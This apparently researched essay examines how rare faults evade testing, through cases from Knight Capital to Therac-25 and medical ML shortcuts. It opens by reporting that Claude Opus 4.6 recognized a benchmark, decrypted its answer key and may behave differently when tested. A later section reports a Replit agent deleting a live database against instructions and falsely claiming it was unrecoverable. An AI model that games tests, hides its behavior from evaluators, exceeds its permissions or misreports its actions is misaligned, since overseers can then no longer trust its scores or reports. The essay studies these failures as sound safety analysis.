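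Testing a language model poses a difficulty that testing a car does not, because the model may recognize the test and act differently in it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports two such cases among 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In both, after long and fruitless searches, Opus 4.6 wrote that the question might come from a test, worked out which test it was, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. That is a low rate, and searching for an answer key is different from hiding a dangerous fault. But the count includes only cases in which the model both wrote down its suspicion and used it to get the answer.

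Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had early access to the same model. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior but could not tell whether the model would act the same way when it thought nobody was testing it. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developers' intentions) without substantial further experiments.

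Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests, at random, and always behaves well in those. Then n clean tests count as only (1 − r)n, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/[(1 − r)n] on its failure rate in real use. If it recognizes 90% of its tests, a thousand clean ones give a bound of 3% instead of 0.3%, and if it recognizes all of them, they give no bound.

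## In which automation failures did one rare fault do most of the harm?

Some rare faults get through every test and are discovered only when they do damage. Investigators have reconstructed a few of these failures in enough detail to establish how the system had performed before, what triggered the failure, how much of the total harm came from that one fault, what assumption or logic lay behind it, and whether anyone had examined that reasoning. The best-documented failures are famous because they ended badly, so they can show that one rare fault sometimes does most of the harm, but not how often this happens.

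### Knight Capital

In 2011 and 2012, the broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. An automated router split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The main account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

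The router had once used code called Power Peg, which counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which would now keep trading indefinitely if switched on.

Nothing triggered the fault in Knight's old Power Peg code for seven years. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. As with Waymo's school-bus fault, the changes were dangerous only in combination.

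When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them. The SEC also describes an accident in October 2011, when another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The router fault accounts for 98% of the two losses combined.

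Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

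When Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls the year before, they listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the loss, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. The technician's check is a simple form of inspection and the retest is an outcome test, so Knight's failure does not favor either method. A working limit on the account would have reduced the loss even if nobody had found the fault.

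### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX began carrying passengers in May 2017 and had no fatal crash for 17 months. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157.

In both cases the trigger was a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when this reading indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

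The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, when MCAS began forcing the nose down on the first flight after a mechanic replaced a sensor. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day's crew had neither a third pilot nor a note about the switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control.

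Faulty MCAS activations contributed to both crashes, which killed all 346 people on board. The committee's staff also blamed Boeing's management for withholding information, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for weak oversight. They reported allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines.

Boeing's engineers had assumed pilots would be the backup. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a pilot to recognize and react to this kind of malfunction. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could not find any record of having told the FAA. The project's chief engineer said he first learned of the test in 2020.

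The analysis had other gaps. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had "identified and not analyzed" the case of false data from one sensor. The engineers had also finished their study of possible failures before they changed MCAS during flight testing, and had not repeated it. They assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one. Boeing nonetheless concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in a review.

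The MAX is a poor example of a fault that testing could not find, because a simulator test exposed the false assumption four years before the aircraft entered service. Boeing did not redesign the system or require more training in response.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On December 3, 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, or about one every two years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

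That forecast was alarming over 30 years but much less so over a few months. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and even in March 2019 only 387 were in service. If every aircraft carried the same risk, a fleet of 387 would have about one crash every 25 years. The chance of a crash between the estimate and July would be only 2% or 3%, which may help explain why officials thought they could wait.

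The second crash came 14 weeks later. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash that soon was about 1%, or 2% if the fleet averaged only half its full size over the 30 years. The estimate was probably too low, though the FAA could have been very unlucky.

A probable reason is the assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. The committee's staff describe three flights on which MCAS activated falsely. Two crashed, and on the third an extra pilot helped the crew. If 99 in 100 crews could cope, the chance of two or more failures in three flights would be about 0.03%. Other crews may have handled a false activation that nobody reported, so the true failure rate was probably below two in three. But even a rate of one in ten would presumably have raised the FAA's forecast from 15 crashes to about 150.

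Boeing responded to the committee's findings by saying it had learned "many hard lessons", according to CBS News, and the FAA said it would work with the committee on improvements.

### The Therac-25

The MAX's designers relied on a pilot to catch the software's mistakes, whereas the designers of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, removed most of the hardware that had caught such mistakes in earlier models. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no government officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits and regulators' papers.

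The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used in electron treatment, and needed a metal target and filter between the beam and the patient. A rotating table moved the right equipment into place. If the machine fired the strong beam with the table in the wrong position, the patient received many times the intended dose.

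A cancer center in Tyler, Texas, had used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients without a serious accident. On March 21, 1986, an operator there typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The patient should have received a dose of 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the dose had been too low. Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction and another patient received an overdose. Both patients died of their injuries.

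After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the center's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the operator's keystrokes with her and found that the overdose occurred only when she edited quickly. He needed some practice to type fast enough to reproduce the error himself. Slow typists could have tested the machine for years without seeing the fault, which became more likely as operators gained experience and typed faster.

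In January 1987, a different fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington. The software skipped its check of the table's position whenever a counter read zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. A tester pressing the button at random would have needed about 765 attempts for a 95% chance of doing the same, and the table would also have had to be in the wrong position each time. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

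The Tyler fault accounts for two of the six overdoses and two of the three deaths that Leveson and Turner attribute to the overdoses. The first three overdoses remain unexplained, though the Yakima fault may have caused one of them. No single coding error can therefore explain all six overdoses, but the assumption that software could safely take over from hardware underlay the faults.

AECL had analyzed the machine's safety in 1983 but left out software errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The company's quality assurance manager later said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours of use. Even if no overdose occurred in those hours, the rule of three would only show that the rate was below about one overdose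 per 900 hours.

A mistaken inspection then delayed the discovery of the real faults. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch and redesigned it. AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although it had not established the cause of the accident. After the first overdose at the Yakima hospital, in December 1985, staff cited that figure as a reason not to suspect the machine.

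The Tyler fault, which killed two people on the Therac-25, was also in the software of an older model, the Therac-20. There it was only a nuisance, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use the machine kept making unusual edits, and it kept blowing fuses, sometimes three times a week, but nobody was hurt.

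The US Food and Drug Administration reached a similar conclusion. In February 1987, one of its officials wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. It required AECL to correct the known errors and add hardware interlocks, which stop the beam if the equipment is out of position. In her 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that software now often controls the remaining hardware backups.

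### Cruise

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because its faults were coding errors. They thought most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left out some condition the system would encounter. The Cruise accident is closer to that description, since the car followed a rule that was reasonable after a minor collision but dangerous in the situation it was in.

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. In April 2023, it reported that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. But in August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

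On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and put her in the path of a Cruise car, as Luu recounts in a summary of the company's investigation. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had failed to detect where she was and had misjudged both its own position and which part of it had hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that these errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

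California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the state said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise later acknowledged that it had not. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

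The harm to people was much smaller. Cruise estimated in a November 2023 recall filing that the fault could lead to a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 5 million miles. The fault alone would therefore have caused serious crashes at about 5% to 50% of the human rate. Cruise's cars could have kept this fault and still done less harm on average than human drivers if they were otherwise much safer. Testing would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering the fault.

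Most of the damage to Cruise thus came from a loss of trust, partly caused by how its managers dealt with regulators. Inspecting the software might have prevented the dragging, but not the failure to disclose it.

It is hard to tell whether anyone at Cruise had asked what the pull-over rule would do if a person were under the car. Koopman (2024) analyzed the accident using Exponent's redacted technical report and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which deals largely with who knew what and when. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

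### Ariane 5

Knight never retested its old code, and AECL left software errors out of its safety analysis. But examining the relevant assumption does not always prevent a failure. The engineers of Ariane 5, a European rocket, examined theirs and reached the wrong answer.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. Its guidance units ran software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 5, the number grew too large, and the guidance unit shut down and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The computer treated it as flight data and swiveled the engines to correct a deviation that had not happened.

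The backup unit could not take over because it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. This was a common-cause failure, since both units ran the same software and received the same kind of data. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the rule that shut the units down to designers who had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover, but not for design errors that both units would share. The calculation that failed had no purpose after takeoff. On Ariane 4, engineers had kept it running into the flight so that a late pause in the countdown would not force them to start again, but Ariane 5 did not need this feature.

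During the original design, engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables that could become too large and added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster.

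The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against flight-path data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification. The reasons for leaving the variables unprotected were not in the source code, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble finding them, let alone the mistake in them.

A suitable test would have found the fault, since investigators reproduced the failure after the accident by running the software with the real flight path. In 1992, engineers had decided against using real guidance units in full flight simulations, for reasons that the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board called technically valid but risky. Even a test with real units would have needed the new rocket's flight path, because the software would have passed with Ariane 4's. The inspection and the tests both failed because they left out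 the new flight path.

The board recommended that reviewers from outside the project consider "the substance of arguments", instead of merely checking that someone had carried out each verification. It also wanted engineers to list the assumptions in the code and compare them with the conditions of use. It objected to the quality of the earlier review. But people who propose more inspection usually assume the review will be good, and Ariane's engineers presumably thought their own review was good too.

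### AI agents as operators

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit caused a well-known accident on a far smaller scale. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application when it deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit apologized and began separating development databases from live ones.

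The 13-hour Amazon Web Services outage that Perrett and colleagues trace to AI-written code is a larger candidate, but its length does not measure the harm it did.

Lemkin's instruction resembled Knight's $2 million limit, because neither was connected to anything that could enforce it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance of a failure from the chance that it leads to harm:

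expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average loss when harm occurs

The middle term depends on how freely the system can act, how quickly people notice a mistake and how easily they can stop it. The formula is useful for thinking about agents, which can often delete files or send payments without approval.

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight less convincingly. They take a loss of $440 million, assume a maximum of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm, and infer that the software installation had a 98% chance of failing. But $440 million is what Knight lost on one day, and the formula gives an average over many installations. If only one installation in a hundred had failed this way, the loss on that day could have been just as large. They also estimate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss by 83%, but this follows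 from their assumption that oversight would lower the chance of a failure leading to harm from 90% to 15%.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Record before | Share of harm from the fault | Harm to people | Harm to the company or project | Had anyone examined the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 17 months without a fatal crash | Both fatal crashes | 346 deaths on board | Grounded fleet | Partly, but a failed simulator test did not change the design |
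| Knight Capital | One earlier loss of $7.5 million | 98% of the two losses | No injuries | More than $460 million | No |
| Therac-25 | More than 500 patients treated at Tyler | Two of six overdoses and two of three deaths, from the Tyler fault | Three deaths and three serious injuries | Lawsuits and a recall | No, because the 1983 analysis left out software errors |
| Cruise | Fewer collisions than human drivers, by its own count | Most of the harm to the company, together with its handling of regulators | One serious injury | Loss of permits, then of the service | Unclear |
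| Ariane 5 | Same software worked on Ariane 4 | The whole mission | No injuries | Rocket and four satellites | Yes, wrongly |

Harm to people and harm to the company should be counted separately because they can lead to different decisions. A robotaxi company's managers have good reason to treat an accident like Cruise's as a catastrophe, since one such accident can end the business. A regulator who counts injuries might prefer to keep the company running if its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Knight's failure mostly harmed Knight itself, although its trades also moved share prices, which gave some other investors worse prices and some better ones.

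Of these systems, only Cruise's had a published comparison with the human operators it was replacing. MCAS was an addition to a piloted aircraft, and the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 took over from earlier machines. The failures show that a good record can hide a fault that does most of the harm, but they are weaker evidence that a machine can beat people on average and still do more harm overall. Cruise's system comes closest to showing this, but its fault may have been too rare to cancel a large safety advantage.

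Studying only disasters also makes it hard to judge the value of inspection. Investigators work backwards from an accident and usually find an assumption that nobody had checked properly, but they might find just as many unchecked assumptions in systems that never failed. To learn whether such assumptions predict catastrophes, someone would have to inspect systems that failed and systems that didn't, without knowing which were which. A list of disasters leaves out those that inspection prevented. The Ariane board noted that reviews in a program of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and hardly anyone outside such a program hears about them.

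## How can a system be right on average for the wrong reasons?

The guidance software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had worked well on Ariane 4 because the older rocket never built up enough horizontal speed to make it fail. A machine-learning model can likewise succeed by relying on something that happens to accompany the right answer in all the data its developers have.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Patients too ill to walk have their X-rays taken in bed by a portable machine, which prints a small mark on the image. The model could learn to look for cloudy patches in the lungs (the lung rule) or for the mark (the mark rule).

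| Patient | Cloudy patches | Portable mark | Lung rule's answer | Mark rule's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Yes | Yes | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Test 2 | Yes | Yes | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Test 3 | No | No | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Test 4 | No | No | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Later 1 | No | Yes | Healthy | Pneumonia | Healthy |
| Later 2 | Yes | No | Pneumonia | Healthy | Pneumonia |

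Both rules diagnose every test patient correctly. The last two patients arrive after the hospital starts using the portable machine for routine checks and sending some pneumonia patients to the main X-ray department. The mark rule misdiagnoses both, and the second goes home untreated.

More test cases help only if the two rules disagree on some of them. If the lung rule is always right, the mark rule's error rate is the share of patients on whom the rules disagree. When that share is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of including no such patient, so the mark rule usually scores 100%. If the new routine raises the share to 1 in 5, the unchanged model is wrong for 20% of patients.

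Training does not reliably favor the right rule. It adjusts a model until its answers match the examples, and a printed mark on an X-ray may be easier to detect than a cloudy lung. Chance also affects which rule the model learns. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* points out that randomness in training can produce a range of models from the same method.

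### Asthma and pneumonia

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), they trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients from 78 US hospitals and tested them on another 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died. Each model picked the patients it rated most likely to survive. When the models picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those picked had died.

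Every patient in the data had been in a hospital. To use the models for deciding who could stay at home, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They acknowledged this assumption, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already listed as a limitation in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have produced the ideal data, but it would have been unethical.

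*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model, made up of readable rules, that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had followed the model and sent these patients home, they would have lost that treatment and their risk of death would have been much higher.

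Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had the same kind of care. The asthma rule therefore improved a model's score. A test with ten times as many of these patients would have supported the rule even more strongly.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine the facts about a patient using hundreds of learned weights that are hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. On the hospital data described above, the gap was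 only about 0.02.

The researchers nevertheless decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma rule too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and correct it. The researchers knew ways to remove the asthma problem from a neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They gave pregnancy as a possible example, since pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more intensive treatment.

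Some of this story is inference. Researchers saw the asthma rule in the rule-based model, in logistic regression and in a newer readable model that Caruana's team built from the same data, but nobody saw it in a neural network. The 2015 paper says the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says "probably". The 2015 paper also gives no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how they fared there. No hospital used a neural network to send these patients home, so nobody knows how many it would have harmed or how often doctors would have overruled it.

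Giving up the neural network probably reduced accuracy only slightly on the hospital data. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of one another. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients, and typically about 450,000, to show reliably that another model's error rate differed from that of logistic regression.

Whether a reason is wrong can depend on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the uncorrected model is suitable for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. London, who defends accurate models that nobody can explain, would also want evidence that the model worked for treatment decisions.

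### X-ray models that read the labels

Medical imaging models have many chances to learn something like the mark rule. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on X-rays from two hospital systems, one with far more pneumonia than the other. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems but only 0.815 on images from a third. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system had an AUC of 0.861.

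An extreme version of the same problem occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers published models that seemed to detect the disease very accurately, but many had trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to tell positive X-rays from negative ones, without detecting the disease itself.

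DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to find out what the models learned. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. The models did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images instead also did well on new images from their own source but badly on images from elsewhere.

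DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image's edges or the letters that technicians add to show the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

To check this, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative image, the new letters raised the model's output by 13.85 in log odds, multiplying the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. On the positive image, the swap divided the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. The test used only one pair of images, but it confirmed that the letters could affect the prediction, which a saliency map alone could not prove.

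An outcome test had already revealed a problem, because the models performed worse at new hospitals, and inspection then showed why. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals may miss some shortcuts. Their models also used the patient's position in the image, and this cue still worked on the Spanish X-rays. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease.

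Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searched four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast that would reveal the diagnosis. It found them in the collection that computer scientists had assembled but not in the three that medical professionals had curated. This search would not have found other cues, such as the letters.

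The faulty models probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the models' clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Right answers from language models

A language model can explain its answer, so researchers can ask whether the explanation makes medical sense. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models that a hospital could run on its own computer, using the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. The three larger models would have ranked between about 600th and 3,000th in the country, high enough to choose almost any specialty.

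To test the models' reasoning, the researchers used 108 questions for which doctors had published comments on both the right and wrong options. Each model had to give a one-sentence reason for choosing or rejecting every option. A larger language model then compared these reasons with the doctors' comments. It accepted reasons that differed from the doctors' if they were medically correct and sufficient, and marked reasons wrong if they were false, irrelevant or too vague.

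In 13% to 38% of correct answers, depending on the model, the model rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. The models' confidence did not distinguish these answers from the rest. Each question has three wrong options, so the share of individual reasons that were unsound is lower, roughly 5% to 15% if the judge graded all three and the errors were independent.

The researchers also gave two of the models 171 questions that came with a medical image. The models' accuracy didn't change when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with one from another question. The models seem to have answered from the text, so their scores are weak evidence that they can read an image.

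Other studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | Correct answers with an unsound reason for rejecting an option | 13–38%, by model |
| *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* | Evaluations, right or wrong, with a reasoning error | 8.8% overall, 1.7–26.7% by model |
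| Rheumatoid arthritis study cited in *Reasoning4Sciences* | Reasoning texts with a medically incorrect step | About 68% |

In a study of physics problems, 24 of 154 correct answers contained a reasoning error. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) covers 1,008 evaluations of 17 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was among those with the lowest rate. The arthritis figure comes secondhand from a survey, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), which reports that the model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly. A long text has more places for a mistake, so a rate per text tends to be higher than a rate per sentence.

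Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), two Claude models assessed explanations for 236 correct exam answers. Their agreement was 0.65 on what kind of reasoning an explanation used, but only 0.42 on whether it was faithful, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A system may also give a sound explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the findings behind each answer. The researchers then deleted one finding at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the findings. Deleting a finding changed the answer 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% of the time when it was incorrect.

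Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and justify it afterwards. But the remaining reasons may be enough to support the answer, just as a doctor with five good reasons for a diagnosis will usually keep it after losing one. Deletions also changed fewer answers on easy questions, where several pieces of evidence are most likely to support the same answer.

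### From a wrong reason to a disaster

These rates are far too high for every unsound reason to be dangerous. Suppose a quarter of a model's decisions rest on an unsound reason and one decision in a million causes a disaster. Even if every disaster came from an unsound reason, only one unsound reason in 250,000 would cause a disaster. An inspector who reported every unsound reason would make the dangerous one very hard to find.

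A wrong reason causes a disaster only if the system meets a case where the wrong rule and the right one give different answers, someone acts on the wrong answer, and the action does great harm. Often at least one of these conditions isn't met. The pneumonia data recorded a blood test as zero if the result was normal or if nobody had ordered it, and Caruana's readable model treated zero as a sign of low risk. Doctors tend to skip the test for patients who look healthy, so the model was partly relying on their habits. This is a poor reason to call someone healthy, but it works as long as doctors keep those habits.

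*Information-seeking failures* reports 93 reasoning errors, of which 10 were high severity, none were critical (able to harm a patient directly) and the rest were low or medium. But by the rule of three, 1,008 evaluations without a critical error show only that the rate of such errors is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still be far too high for a system used on millions of patients.

The asthma rule was more dangerous than most because using the model would have created the conditions in which the rule failed. The rule also applied to every asthma patient, so many hospitals using the same model could have made the same mistake. But it would have harmed patients one at a time, and doctors might have noticed the problem after some deaths. The example is therefore strong evidence that a model with a good test score can contain a harmful rule, but weaker evidence about single catastrophes.

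Sound reasoning can also fail, as it did for the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether their X-ray models might correctly learn what COVID-19 looks like in the lungs and still do badly at a hospital that identifies cases by laboratory test, because some infected patients have normal X-rays. The researchers therefore counted as positive only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. Performance still fell, so infected patients with normal X-rays were not the main explanation, but the researchers could not have ruled this explanation out by checking only whether the models' reasoning was sound.

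### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should avoid the problem by choosing models they can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of building a model nobody understands and then using a second method to explain it. The explanation cannot always match the model, because if it did, people could use the explanation in the model's place. If the explanation is correct for 90% of the model's decisions, users do not know which 10% it gets wrong.

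Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, many different models often predict about equally well, and she expects at least one of them to be simple. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of past offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. She adds that a readable model helps its makers find errors in their data, which can make the next version more accurate.

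Caruana's model works in a way that supports her case. It gives each fact about a patient a score, adds scores for a few pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability:

total = baseline + sum of single scores + sum of pair scores

p = 1/(1 + e^(−total))

A total of −2.2 gives a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, which raises that risk to at least about 23%. Each score has its own graph, so a doctor can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and set its score to zero without retraining the model. The graphs also showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk. The 1990s researchers had not noticed this, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that more intensive care explains it too.

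On the hospital data, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two less readable methods. Caruana's team did not rerun the neural network, but if it beat logistic regression by about 0.02, its AUC would be roughly 0.86, about the same as the readable model's. On a much larger task, predicting hospital readmission within 30 days, the readable model practically tied with the best alternative, 0.783 to 0.784.

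The usual reply is that readable models are sometimes less accurate, and that accuracy saves lives. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues compared 11 models in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005) and found that a neural network predicted deaths and severe complications best. They argued that even a small gain in accuracy could noticeably improve care because pneumonia is so common. If a readable model misses more high-risk patients, people who prefer it need a reason to think the black box's hidden faults would harm even more patients.

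A model can also be readable in principle but too large to read in full. Caruana's model for predicting hospital readmission had 4,456 terms, so the researchers explained each patient's prediction by showing the six terms that added most to the risk. A doctor can check those six, but a dangerous rule that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed among the other terms.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs as well. This rule would often prohibit black boxes for predictions from hospital records, where readable models often perform as well. It restricts the use of language models much less, because nobody has built a readable one with comparable abilities.

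## Does inspecting the reasoning find dangerous faults that outcome tests miss?

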